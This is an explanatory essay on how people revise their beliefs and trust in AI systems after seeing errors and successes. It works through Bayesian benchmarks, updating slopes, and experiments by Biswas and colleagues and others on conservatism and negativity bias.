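This is a Beta distribution with average $p$. If each answer is right with probability $\theta$, independently of the others, the chance of seeing $c$ correct and $f$ incorrect answers is proportional to $\theta^{c}(1-\theta)^{f}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the two expressions, which adds their exponents and gives another Beta distribution. Its average is the new belief given by the formula. Statisticians call this the Beta-Bernoulli model, since a Bernoulli trial has only two outcomes.

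For a single result, the formula simplifies to a change of $(1-p)/(S+1)$ after a correct answer and $-p/(S+1)$ after an error. At 80% and a prior strength of 10, that is a rise of 1.8 points or a fall of 7.3. An error should move this reader four times as far as a success because the reader expected four successes for every error. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), a model trained on people's judgements predicted that they would revise their belief about one question 46% of the time after seeing a language model get a different question wrong, and 32% of the time after seeing it get one right. A gap in this direction is not by itself a sign of bias, because people who started out expecting success could show one while reasoning correctly.

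If the reader is right about the 80%, the rises and falls cancel out over many reveals. The steps also get smaller as evidence builds up: the second error in a row lowers belief by 6.1 points and the third by 5.1. The order of the results makes no difference, and eventually the starting belief hardly matters. After 100 translations of which 60 were right, the reader's belief should be 0.618 with a prior strength of 10 and 0.604 with a prior strength of 2.

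### Finding out how firmly someone holds a belief

Few people could say how many observations their opinion of a chatbot is worth, so researchers infer the number from two hypothetical questions. Biswas and colleagues applied this benchmark to people working with a simulated AI. Before each task, they asked participants to imagine that the AI's next answer was correct and to estimate how likely the following answer was to be correct. They also asked for the same estimate after an imagined incorrect answer. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who called it the device of imaginary results. In a simulation in *A Comparison of Two Elicitation Methods for a Prior Distribution*, a method based on Good's device was less sensitive to mistakes in people's answers than a rival method.

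If $b^+$ is the belief after the imagined success and $b^-$ the belief after the imagined error, the formula makes the gap between them $1/(S+1)$, so

$$S = \frac{1}{b^+ - b^-} - 1$$

Someone who answers 82% and 73% has a gap of 0.09 and a prior strength of about 10, while someone who answers 87% and 53% has a gap of 0.34 and a prior strength of about 2.

People's actual answers often do not fit the model. A person who starts at 80% might say 85% after a success and 75% after an error. Those answers sound sensible, but the rise implies a prior strength of 3 and the fall implies 15. Firm beliefs are also hard to measure in whole percentages. A gap of two points between the answers after a success and after an error implies a prior strength of 49, and a gap of one point implies 99, so rounding alone can double the estimate.

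Some answers can't be used to estimate prior strength, such as a higher belief after an error than after a success, or the same belief after both. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed the same experiment and obtained usable estimates from 440 of the 720 sets of answers, one for each person and task. The researchers assumed a prior strength of 10 for another 216 sets and assigned none to the remaining 64. They also repeated the analysis assuming 5 or 20. This check is necessary because the benchmark fall after one error, starting from 80%, is 13.3 points with a prior strength of 5 and only 3.8 with 20.

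A benchmark built from people's own answers tests whether they react as they said they would. Someone who is too stubborn, both when imagining the correct answer and when seeing it, will seem to update correctly, because their answers imply a high prior strength and therefore a small benchmark change. Judging whether the prior strength is itself reasonable takes outside information, mainly about how much AI systems differ. A starting belief of 80% with a prior strength of 10 means believing that the true accuracy is 80%, give or take about 12 percentage points (one standard deviation). With a prior strength of 2, the margin is about 23 points. A reader who knows that the available translation systems differ in accuracy by about 12 points has good reason for a prior strength near 10.

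The two hypothetical answers also determine only how far belief should move at the first step. Suppose someone thinks there is a two-thirds chance that a system is 95% accurate and a one-third chance that it is 50% accurate, so their average belief is 80%. One error should lower this belief to 57.5% and a second to about 51%, and it can never go below 50%. Under a Beta distribution with the same first step, the second error would lower it to about 45%. This example is rather artificial, but it shows that someone can depart from the benchmark after several errors and still be reasoning correctly.

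### The updating slope

The updating slope is the change people report divided by the change the benchmark prescribes. If belief falls from 80% to 76% when it should have fallen to 72.7%, the slope is 4/7.3, or 0.55. A slope of 1 matches the benchmark, a slope below 1 means people under-react, and a slope above 1 means they over-react. Researchers usually estimate the slope by fitting a line to many reported changes plotted against the prescribed ones.

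Biswas and colleagues calculated each prescribed change from the belief an ideal reasoner would have reached by then, which may differ from the belief the person last reported. If the person at 76% sees a second error, for example, the prescribed fall is 6.1 points, from 72.7% to 66.7%. Someone who reacts late and then catches up can therefore have a slope below 1 on the first result and above 1 on the second.

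An average slope of 0.5 could mean that everyone moves half as far as they should, or that half the people move the full distance and the rest don't move. Rounding could also explain part of the shortfall. With a prior strength of 10, a correct answer should raise belief from 80% to 81.8%, and a person who thinks in multiples of five will report 80% again.

Errors in measuring prior strength affect the slope. If someone's prior strength is 10 but the researcher estimates it as 5, the researcher will calculate that their belief should fall by 13.3 points after an error by the AI. If they correctly lower it by 7.3 points, their slope is 0.55 and they appear to under-react by almost half.

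### When trust should hardly move

A high prior strength is the simplest good reason for a small change in trust. Most of the others apply when the result isn't the clean, independent observation that the formula assumes.

If the reference answer is doubtful or the task has several acceptable answers, the person can't be sure that the system made an error. Their new belief in the system should then be an average of what it would be after a success and after an error, weighted by how likely each is. For the careless reader who still gives the translation a 56% chance of being right, the average is 77.8%, a fall of about 2 points, compared with 7 points after a definite error.

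Hand-picked examples can carry even less information. In the 2018 pilot, the researchers deliberately chose a misleading translation to show one group. If participants knew that the researchers would have included a bad translation however good the system was, they had no reason to change their estimate of its accuracy. Screenshots of chatbot errors on social media have the same weakness, because a system with millions of users will produce plenty of errors to post even if it is right 99% of the time. The screenshots show that a certain error is possible but give very little evidence of how common it is.

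Selection can also affect an experiment whose examples look like an ordinary sample. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) had 418 people in the UK each judge an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Every set had to include certain cases, including a confident but wrong prediction, so the AI's accuracy within a set could differ from its overall accuracy, which the researchers had told participants at the start. The researchers compared people's judgements with both figures. If the two figures differed, someone who ignored the 15 cases and relied on the overall figure would look well calibrated against that figure but badly calibrated against the accuracy within the set.

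The formula also assumes that all the system's answers are of one kind. If errors occur only when the system plans journeys, people should lower their expectations of its travel plans and mostly keep their expectations of its grammar. Biswas and colleagues treated a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational benchmark. That seems too strict, because a model that is good at one task is often good at others. If an error in travel planning counts a fifth as much as an error on a question about a picture, one such error should lower an 80% expectation of a correct answer about a picture to 8/10.2, or 78.4%. People may well assume a closer connection. According to *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), they expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they are not.

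Related errors should also count for less than independent ones. If a translator gets *chicas* wrong three times in one letter, that should count as closer to one error than to three.

An error made by an old version of a system is weak evidence about the new one. One way to allow for this is to count each old result as a fraction of an observation. One model that Biswas and colleagues fitted in their reanalysis multiplies the weight of every earlier result by a fixed fraction each time a new one arrives. With a fraction of 0.8, a result from ten answers ago counts for about a tenth of a new one. A software update happens all at once, so the discount would make more sense when the version changes. It should also apply to everything else the person knew about the old version. If a hundred past observations are worth only ten after an update, the first few results from the new version should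 change belief much more than they otherwise would.

### When a larger change is right

New users have reason to react strongly because their starting belief rests on little experience. At a prior strength of 2, trust should fall by 27 points after one error, although this may look like an overreaction to someone who has used the system for a year.

Some errors also reveal more about a system's ability than others. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe a model in which a single ability determines performance on every task, so failing an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than failing a hard one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a system is strong and a 20% chance that it is weak. A strong system fails 2% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, while a weak system fails 20% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones. One failure on a hard task should lower the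 chance that the system is strong from 80% to 74%, while one failure on an easy task should lower it to 29%.

When a person sits a maths exam, an error on an easy problem is a worse sign than an error on a hard one, but this needn't be true of AI. Dreyfuss and Raux gave 414 school maths problems to ChatGPT 3.5, which is now long out of date. It got 82% of them right, and it was no more likely to fail the problems that people found harder. An error on an easy problem was therefore no worse a sign than an error on a hard one, and a large drop in trust would have been an over-reaction. How far such an error should move trust in a current system depends partly on whether that system makes more errors on problems that people find harder.

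Learning why a system failed can justify a large change in trust within a narrow area. A reader who learns that the translator always translates *chicas* as "girls" should expect it to get almost every sentence about small screens wrong, but should trust its other translations only slightly less.

The formula counts a wrong date and a wrong drug dose as one error each, which is correct for estimating how often the system is right. The seriousness of an error affects how sure a person needs to be before relying on the system. Someone who will use it only if it has at least a 75% chance of being right should stop using it if a single error lowers their estimate from 80% to 73%. A small change in belief can therefore justify a complete change in reliance.

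### Why a trust rating is not enough

Suppose someone rates their trust in a system at 6 out of 7, sees an error and changes the rating to 5. If a 6 meant 90% accuracy to this person and a 5 meant 60%, they lowered their estimate of its accuracy by 30 percentage points. If the two ratings meant 85% and 80%, they lowered it by 5. If the right change was 7 points, the same two ratings show an over-reaction in the first case and an under-reaction in the second.

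There is no standard way to convert trust ratings into accuracy, and the conversion probably differs from person to person. *How Do We Measure Trust in Visual Data Communication?* (2022) points out that two people with the same level of trust may choose different points on a scale. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) tried to give scores on one trust questionnaire a more general meaning. They had 938 people fill it in about police facial recognition or payment by face, and also pick one of seven descriptions, from complete distrust to complete trust. In one of their two studies, some neighbouring descriptions did not correspond to reliably different scores, so they merged the seven into four. They acknowledge that it is problematic to claim that such descriptions are equally spaced. Even if scores and descriptions matched perfectly, we still would not know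 what accuracy people have in mind when they say that they "mostly" trust a system.

Rescaling the ratings doesn't help either. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot that combines users' ratings with how often they accept its output to produce a trust score between 0 and 1. It then subtracts a trustworthiness score on the same scale. But the trustworthiness score depends on an observer's judgement of how much each event matters, not on measured output quality, so a difference of 0.2 between the two scores isn't 20 percentage points of overtrust. Ding and colleagues conclude that the comparison should use the underlying evidence instead of the scores.

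Ratings can still show the direction of a change in trust, as well as extreme insensitivity to how reliable a system is. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) says that researchers typically test whether trust is appropriate by varying how trustworthy a system is and measuring how much people rely on it. If large groups gave the same average rating to a system they had seen fail half the time and to one they had seen fail a tenth of the time, something would be wrong whatever the ratings meant. But ratings can't show that people changed their trust by only half as much as they should have.

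To support that claim, researchers need a measure of belief in percentages. The simplest solution is to ask participants to state their beliefs as percentages alongside their ratings. Researchers can then also work out what each person's ratings correspond to. Ventura and colleagues asked participants for trust, trustworthiness and estimated accuracy for every skin lesion, and paid a bonus for good accuracy estimates. Participants had difficulty telling the three apart. A rating of a single case may mostly be an estimate of accuracy, or people may just give similar answers to similar questions in a row.

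Researchers can also convert bids into expected success rates. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The computer drew a price at random, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best bid is exactly what using the tool is worth to the bidder, so someone who expects it to succeed 60% of the time and doesn't mind risk should bid 30 cents. People who had seen one error bid 27 cents on average, which corresponds to a 54% success rate, and people who had seen five bid 21 cents, which corresponds to 42%. Their caution may partly reflect dislike of risk or doubts about their own ability to write the prompts.

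The two groups differed by 12 percentage points after seeing success rates that differed by 40. If two groups start with the same belief and see nine and five successes out of ten, they should end up $4/(S+10)$ apart, where $S$ is the strength of their prior belief. That is 20 points when $S$ is 10, and about 12 points, the difference Anthis and colleagues observed, when $S$ is 23. They did not measure prior strength, so their participants may have reacted too little or may have started with firm opinions about AI.

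## How far stated beliefs move in practice

Anthis and colleagues did not measure how strongly people held their initial beliefs, so they could not tell whether people had reacted too little or had started with firm opinions. Biswas and colleagues did measure this and found that people's stated beliefs about an AI moved, on average, about half as far as they should have under the Bayesian benchmark. In August 2026 they published a reanalysis showing that most stated beliefs had not moved at all, which makes that average much harder to interpret.

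### Half the prescribed change

Biswas and colleagues recruited 293 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They excluded 18 who failed comprehension checks and 35 who broke the rules, for example by trying to get at the stored solutions. The remaining 240 each answered ten questions about grammar, ten about planning trips and ten about pictures, giving 7,200 answers in all. The AI was a script set to be right 30%, 60% and 90% of the time on these tasks, with its errors placed at random. Each task came first, second and third equally often.

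After each question, participants saw the AI's answer, the correct answer and, if they had given one, their own. They then reported their beliefs again. The AI had clearly succeeded or failed each time, so some good reasons for a small change in belief, such as uncertainty about which answer was correct, did not apply.

The updating slope was 0.52, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.40 to 0.64. This estimate uses the 343 of 720 sets of ten reports for which the participant's answers to the hypothetical questions passed the strictest checks. With looser checks, or with an assumed prior strength for people whose answers were unusable, the slope was between 0.47 and 0.49. Before fitting the line, the researchers subtracted each person's average change within the task, so the slope describes how beliefs rose and fell from one question to the next and excludes any steady drift over the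 ten questions.

After every question, participants also rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about trusting the system and one about being able to rely on it. These ratings could show whether trust moves as slowly as stated belief, and what probability people have in mind when they choose a 4, but Biswas and colleagues report no results for them. The trust scores in their results come from a questionnaire about trusting automation in general, which participants filled in before the experiment. The finding of one half therefore applies to stated beliefs, and whether trust in the system moved by a similar amount is still an open question.

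### Carryover from one task to the next

People carried part of their belief from one task into the next. If someone's belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task, it was 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next, depending on the statistical model. Biswas and colleagues call this belief inertia and treat it as irrational, although some carryover is reasonable for the reasons given in the previous section.

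Some or all of the 3 to 4 points may not be carryover. Some people give high numbers for any AI and others give low ones, so beliefs at the end of one task would correlate with beliefs at the start of the next even if nobody learned anything in between. These differences were large in this experiment. Opening beliefs were about 8 points higher for each extra point on the five-point scale of general trust in automation.

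Comparing each person only with themselves removes these differences. In that analysis, 10 extra points at the end of a task went with only 0.4 extra points at the start of the next, which is indistinguishable from zero. But this estimate is probably too low, because each person made only two transitions, from the first task to the second and from the second to the third. Someone who happens to start the second task with an unusually high number will tend to end it high as well. The high start belongs to the first transition and the high end to the second, so starts and ends will seem to move in opposite directions even if there is real carryover.

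The random order of the tasks allows a better test of carryover, because people's habits can't affect which task came before. When Biswas and colleagues used the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task as the only measure of past experience, 10 extra points of accuracy raised the next opening belief by 0.9 points. Someone who had just seen the AI get 90% right would therefore start the next task with a belief about 5 points higher than someone who had just seen it get 30% right. This shows that beliefs do carry over, but it understates how much, because beliefs had only partly caught up with accuracy by the end of each task. If those two people had ended the previous task with beliefs 15 points apart, for example, about a third of that gap would have carried over.

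In this experiment, the expectations participants carried over from one task often misled them about the next. For example, those who moved from picture questions to grammar brought expectations formed on the AI's best task to its worst. Once the researchers adjusted for the previous task, opening beliefs differed by less than 3 points between grammar, travel and pictures, although the AI's accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%. Participants evidently could not tell in advance which tasks the AI would be bad at.

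### Two thirds of the reports did not change

In the reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that people gave exactly the same number before and after a reveal in 67.3% of cases. The change was smaller than five points in 76.4% of cases. Across the reports that the researchers could compare with the benchmark, including unchanged ones, the average change was 4.0 points, so the reports that changed must have moved by about 12 points on average.

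They then recalculated the slope for different parts of the data:

| Reports included | Updating slope | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All with a usable benchmark | 0.494 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| Without the sets that a model of no change fitted best | 0.682 | 0.59 to 0.79 |
| Only sets with at least two changes | 0.719 | 0.62 to 0.84 |
| Only the reports that changed | 0.949 | 0.83 to 1.08 |

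Biswas and colleagues rightly warn against concluding from the last row that people either ignore a result or respond to it correctly.

People can under-react substantially overall even when the reports that moved have a slope of 1. Suppose someone starts at 80% with a prior strength of 10 and sees three errors in a row. Their belief should fall to 72.7%, then 66.7%, then 61.5%. They leave their report unchanged after the first two errors, then lower it by 5.1 points after the third, which is the correct change for that error alone. The one report that moved therefore has a slope of 1, but the person ends up at about 75% instead of 61.5% because they never adjusted for the first two errors. This example is plausible because participants changed their report about once in every three reveals on average.

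Someone who waits until the third error and then catches up in full would lower their stated belief by 18.5 points, 3.6 times the drop that error alone justified. Their final belief would be exactly right, but that one change would look like a large over-reaction.

Selecting only the reports in which belief changed also favours large changes. Suppose people react at half the prescribed rate on average, with some random variation, and move the slider only for a change of at least five points. After an error that should lower belief by 8 points, half of them feel a drop of 7 points and the other half a drop of 1. Only the first group moves the slider, so the reported drop is 88% of the prescribed change, although the average reaction was 50%.

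The size of the changes is another reason for doubt. With a prior strength of 10, the benchmark change after one result is never more than 9.1 points and is usually much less. When participants changed their reports, they moved them by 12 points on average. Unless many participants had much weaker priors than that, many of these changes must have been too large or in the wrong direction, and the slope of 0.949 averages over them.

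### Why a report might stay the same

A person may repeat the same number because their belief hasn't changed, which is real inertia. They may not have taken in the result. They may think in multiples of five or ten, or consider the change too small to report. They may also be tired of the question, or want to appear consistent with their last answer. The slider reading is the same in each case, so researchers have to use indirect evidence to tell these explanations apart.

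There is good evidence that people avoided reporting small changes. Only 87 of the 7,200 reports changed by more than zero but less than two points, although the benchmark regularly calls for changes that small. For someone at 80% with a prior strength of 10, for example, every success calls for a change of less than two points. A model in which people round their beliefs also predicted that 67.2% of reports would stay the same, close to the actual 66.7% in the data used for this comparison. A model of exact Bayesian updating predicted 4.9%. The rounding model's close match is not very surprising, though, because it had two adjustable settings for each person and task.

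Rounding can't fully explain why some participants never changed their reports. Under the benchmark with a prior strength of 10, ten results should halve the distance between a person's belief and the accuracy they have observed. Participants who never changed a report during any task were on average 29.5 points from the AI's actual accuracy at both the start and the end of a task. The benchmark would have brought them to within about 15 points. Rounding to the nearest ten could hide at most five points of that change.

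Very firm beliefs could explain why some people never changed their stated belief. At a prior strength of 50, ten results should close only a sixth of the gap between the stated belief and the results, or about 5 points, and rounding could hide a change that small. The people who never moved did have somewhat higher prior strengths, but this was partly because more of them gave unusable answers to the hypothetical questions and were assigned the assumed value of 10. Someone who never moves the slider after real results may not move it for hypothetical ones. The higher average also suggests that the usable answers mostly implied values below 10.

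Even people who changed their reports moved less than halfway toward the AI's accuracy. They started 30.5 points away and ended 21.1 points away, while halving the distance would have left them about 15 points away. By this rough measure, they moved about three fifths as far as they should have.

Fatigue can explain only a small part of why most reports stayed the same, though it is reasonable to suspect it because each participant answered 138 questions about belief, confidence and trust on top of the tasks themselves. People changed 36% to 37% of their reports after the first three questions of a task and 29% to 33% after later ones, so most reports stayed the same even at the start. One would also expect this slight decline from people who reason well, because each new result should count for less as the evidence builds up.

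People must have noticed at least some of the results, because their reports were more likely to change the further a result was from what they expected. According to the reanalysis, the odds of a change were about 2.2 times as high after a result 80 points from someone's stated belief as after one 20 points away. People may still have paid attention only part of the time, and surprising results may be the ones they noticed.

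Leaving a stated belief unchanged was partly a personal habit. Biswas and colleagues fitted a range of models to each set of ten reports to find which described it best. A model with no change fit best in all three tasks for 42 of the 240 participants, and in none of them for 125. When this model fit best in two of a person's tasks, it also fit best in the third 82% of the time, compared with 11% when it fit best in neither of the other two. The researchers tested whether AI literacy, enjoyment of thinking, general trust in automation or self-confidence predicted this habit, and none did.

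The model comparison provides little evidence about the causes. Among the models that predict a whole set of reports from the starting belief, the no-change model best described 233 of the 656 sets, while exact Bayesian updating best described only 6. But when the researchers simulated people who followed a known model and tried to identify that model from ten reports, they succeeded 60% of the time for the no-change model and 4% of the time for the rounding model. Ten reports per task are too few to distinguish rounding from stubbornness. The method they used to choose between models also favours simple ones, which helps the no-change model because none is simpler.

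To separate some of these explanations, researchers could ask half the participants for their belief after every result and the other half only before the first and after the tenth. The second group should show nearly the full change if people are rounding or tired of the question, but less than that if their beliefs resist change. It would also help to ask participants how many of the ten answers the AI got right. Someone who correctly remembers three but still gives the next answer an 80% chance of being right has noticed the evidence without using it to revise their belief.

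### Errors in the benchmark

The slope can also fall below 1 even when people update perfectly, because researchers have to estimate each person's prior strength. Errors in those estimates add random error to the values on the horizontal axis, which flattens the fitted line. Random error in the belief reports, on the vertical axis, mostly makes the slope less certain.

Say the researchers calculate a prescribed change that is $k$ times the correct one, and that $k$ varies from person to person. If everyone updates correctly and $k$ is unrelated to the size of the correct change, the slope comes out at roughly

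$$\frac{\text{average of } k}{\text{average of } k^2}$$

Suppose everyone's true prior strength is 10, but the estimate is 4.5 for half of them and 21 for the other half. After the first result, the calculated change is twice the correct one for the first half and half the correct one for the second. The average of $k$ is 1.25 and the average of $k^2$ is 2.125, so the slope is 0.59. The errors don't cancel out because the largest calculated changes have the most influence on the line, and those are the ones the researchers overestimated. Small errors in the hypothetical answers, of four or five points each, are enough to turn a prior strength of 10 into an estimate of 4.5.

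The alternative estimates of 0.47 to 0.49 do not rule this out, because Biswas and colleagues assumed prior strengths of 5, 10 or 20 only for people whose answers were unusable. Any errors in the other 440 sets of answers remained.

People may also exaggerate when they answer the hypothetical questions, since asking about an imagined success and then immediately about an imagined error is likely to prompt two different numbers. If the gap between their answers is bigger than it would be after real results, their estimated prior strength will be too low and the prescribed changes too large. They would then under-react compared with their own predictions, but not necessarily compared with a sensible standard.

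A rough calculation suggests that this matters. The average result was about 45 points away from what the participant expected. With a prior strength of 10, surprises of that size should produce an average change of about 3 points per question over ten questions. The actual average was 4.0 points, even counting the reports that didn't change. By that standard, people moved their reports far enough in total, but they did so in a few large jumps, which left them further from the AI's true accuracy than many small steps would have. Participants seem to have learned too slowly how accurate the AI was, but the figure of one half is much less certain.

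### Conservative updating in older research

Psychologists had found under-reaction to evidence long before anyone studied it with AI. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards and others saw that people given evidence about probabilities changed their minds in the right direction but not far enough, which Edwards called conservatism. Daniel Benjamin's 2019 review of errors in probabilistic reasoning also found that people generally under-react to evidence.

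A later experiment, reported in *Belief adjustment* (Henckel, Menzies and colleagues, 2022), avoids the problem of estimating prior strength. It tested 245 students at a British university. A computer chose one of two urns, with a 60% chance of choosing the first. The first urn held seven white balls and three orange, and the second held three white and seven orange. Participants saw eight draws from the chosen urn, with each ball put back before the next draw. After every draw, they stated the probability that it was the first urn. They did this seven times, with a newly chosen urn each time, and could earn up to £18 depending on the accuracy of one of their answers.

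Everyone knew the starting probability and the contents of both urns, so the correct probability after each draw can be calculated exactly. One white ball should raise it from 60% to 78%, and a second to 89%. Every draw is informative, so each one should change the answer at least a little.

Participants nevertheless repeated their previous answer about 47% of the time. Even the group with the plainest version of the task did so 38% of the time. Rounding to whole percentages explained only a small part of this repetition. When Henckel and colleagues fitted a model in which everyone updates after every draw, the typical person moved 52% as far as they should have. The slope for the simulated AI is almost the same, but the two figures are on different scales and the match is probably a coincidence.

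Their preferred model, which gave Biswas and colleagues the idea for their reanalysis, first estimates how likely people are to change their answer, and then how far they move when they do. A typical participant changed their answer about half the time, and when they did, they covered about 82% of the distance to the correct probability. That distance reflects all the evidence since their last change, so someone who waits for three draws and then catches up counts as having updated in full. This makes the 82% easier to interpret than the slope of 0.949 among the reports that moved. The 82% still depends on the model, because people who changed their answers less often tended to move further when they did, and a version of the model that ignored this link gave 61%.

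Henckel and colleagues also tested inattention by giving one group an optional, unpaid counting task during the draws. This group changed their answers 40% of the time instead of about 50%, and when they did change them, they covered 56% of the distance instead of about 80%. Another group had to work out the colour of each ball by checking whether a sum was correct. This made them somewhat less likely to change their answers but had no clear effect on how far they moved. Inattention can therefore lead people to leave their answers unchanged or change them too little, even when they lose money by it. It is unknown whether this happened in the experiment with the simulated AI, but people answering an online survey at home probably have more distractions than students in a laboratory.

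Although people move their stated beliefs too little on average (conservatism), many move them too far. In the preferred model, 87 of the 245 students did so whenever they changed their answer.

Some well-known experiments even found that people usually over-react. The participants received all the information at once and gave too little weight to the starting probability, a mistake known as base-rate neglect. Suppose 5% of a system's translations contain a serious error, and a checker that is right 80% of the time flags one translation. Out of 1,000 translations, the checker will flag 40 of the 50 bad ones and 190 of the 950 good ones, so a flagged translation has about a 17% chance of being bad (40 in 230). Someone who neglects the base rate will say 80%.

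Henckel and colleagues suggest that people underweight a starting probability when they don't regard it as a meaningful anchor, or trust it less than the new evidence. They also mention Benjamin's conjecture that this is more likely when the starting probability is extreme. If Henckel and colleagues are right, how far beliefs move after people see the correct answer should depend on where the starting belief came from. People who have used chatbots for years will probably be slow to give up their opinion of them. A participant who has never seen a particular translation system, and types in 70% only because the survey requires a number, may abandon that number after the first error.

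## Which errors change trust most

An error usually lowers trust by more than a correct answer raises it. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) measured both effects in 75 people who were trying to recognise pictures they had seen earlier. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose between two pictures, saw which one an automated aid suggested, and made a final choice. They then learned whether that choice was right, which also told them whether the aid was right, since there were only two pictures. Finally, they rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

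| First choice | Aid's suggestion | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

When people made the same choices and only the aid's suggestion differed, a wrong suggestion changed trust about three times as much as a right one. Researchers call this negativity bias, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Under the Bayesian benchmark, someone who expects the aid to be right 75% of the time should also give an error three times as much weight as a success. The older experiments that Yang and colleagues review had only one or two failures among 20 to 50 successes, so an even larger asymmetry would have been reasonable in them.

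*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) found the same asymmetry among 50 licensed pharmacists, who checked whether photographed pills matched a prescription. After each decision, they learned whether they and the AI had been right, then rated their trust from 0 to 100. Their ratings changed by an average of 15.8 points after an AI error and 3.0 points after a correct output. That ratio of about five to one would fit someone who expected the AI to be right 84% of the time. The AI was right about 79% of the time in the experiment because the researchers had deliberately included extra errors. The underlying model was 98.5% accurate, and a pharmacist could reasonably have expected such a tool to do better than it did.

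### Algorithm aversion

In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion". Anthis and colleagues summarise it as people abandoning simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and penalising a tool more harshly than they would a human adviser. The asymmetry between errors and successes can't show that people judge tools more harshly than humans, because it involves no comparison with a human. Someone could react more strongly to a machine's errors than to a person's and still react too little to both.

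People might be justified in reacting more harshly to a machine's error than to a person's, because a person may notice the error and do better next time, while a fixed formula will repeat it on every similar case. But avoiding the algorithm is clearly a mistake when it makes fewer errors than the person who replaces it.

Anthis and colleagues cite later experiments that also found the opposite tendency, with people preferring algorithmic to human judgement or relying too much on automated systems. In their own experiment with the diagram tool, participants could compare each attempt with the sketch it was supposed to match. Average bids to use the tool fell gradually, from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five, so people didn't abandon it after a single error. But everyone saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how the first one affected bids, and there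 was no human adviser to compare the tool with.

### Confident errors

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* used a betting game to test how people's trust changes when an AI is confident and wrong. Participants saw 60 questions about invented facts, so that nobody could look up the answers. They bet on whether the AI was right and then learned whether it was, but when it was wrong, they never saw the correct answer.

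In ordinary rounds, the simulated AI was right 70% of the time and its displayed confidence was useful, never exceeding 55% for a wrong answer. One group saw only ordinary rounds. Another saw ten ordinary rounds, then five wrong answers displayed with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more ordinary rounds. The second group bet 5 cents on average, while the first bet 7 cents. In a version of the experiment that varied the number of confident errors, one error had no significant effect, three lowered bets by 0.8 cents, and five lowered them by 1.4 cents. Seven or nine errors lowered bets no more than five did. Correct answers displayed with low confidence also lowered bets, but less than confident errors did.

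The loss of trust lasted through the final 20 rounds, when people who had seen five confident errors bet 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents among people who had seen none. By then, the first group was almost as good at judging the AI's answers, with 90% of its decisions correct compared with 92%.

People's slow recovery of trust seems to reflect the system's record rather than a grudge. In the first ten rounds, a participant would have seen about three answers given with at least 70% confidence, all of them right. After the five errors, the record for such answers was three right out of eight. The remaining 45 rounds added about 12 more, all right, bringing the record to 15 out of 20. Someone who kept count would therefore still have trusted confident answers less at the end than before the errors. A faster recovery would make sense only if they decided that the run of errors was a temporary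 fault.

Participants bet on their own decision about whether the AI was right, so the bets measure how much they trusted themselves to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Misleading confidence from the AI should lower that trust. Low bets don't show that people expected the AI to be wrong more often, because someone certain that it was wrong could bet the full 10 cents.

Continued distrust is harder to justify when a system has improved. Dalhousie University's *Most people dont trust automation* describes an experiment in which an automated system's reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials, yet its users never regained any trust. Someone who simply counted successes and failures would have trusted the system more as its record improved.

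### When the user has accepted the mistake

Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016) found in *How users adjust trust in automation* that people partly forgave a wrong suggestion if it didn't harm the final result. This effect was statistically significant but small in the 2021 experiment. Among people whose first choice was right, trust fell by 5.0 points on a 100-point scale when they switched to the aid's wrong suggestion and by 3.7 when they kept their own choice.

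This difference may be irrational. The aid made one error in either case, so an estimate of its accuracy should fall by the same amount. The difficulty of the pictures doesn't obviously justify the difference either. People are probably more likely to give in to the aid when a picture is hard to remember, and an error on a hard picture should, if anything, reduce trust less.

A more mundane possible explanation is that participants saw only whether their own final choice was right. Those who had followed the bad suggestion saw that they were wrong, while those who had resisted it saw that they were right and had to work out that the aid must have been wrong. Some may not have bothered. Showing participants separately whether the aid was right would test this.

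It also makes sense for system trust to fall further after an error that people accept than after one they catch, even if a belief report shouldn't. A caught error does little harm, but an accepted one shows that people can't always protect themselves from the system's mistakes. That makes the system less useful to them than an equally accurate one whose errors are easier to spot. The same reasoning would explain why trust rose by 1.9 points when the aid corrected a wrong first choice, but by only 1.2 when it agreed with a right one.

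Output trust should fall further when a reader believed a wrong translation before seeing the reference answer. A reader who had already rejected the translation has little trust in it left to lose.

In the pharmacy experiment, one version of the AI stayed silent unless it disagreed with the pharmacist. When it wrongly challenged a correct decision to accept the pills, trust fell by about 18 points. When it stayed silent because it agreed with a pharmacist who had wrongly rejected the right pills, trust fell by about 11. Pharmacists may have been more lenient about an error they had also made, but the 11-point figure comes from fewer than 30 cases. The wrong challenges also interrupted people's work, and Kim and colleagues point out that their experiment can't separate annoyance at the interruption from a reaction to the bad advice.

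### Clumsy errors and misleading ones

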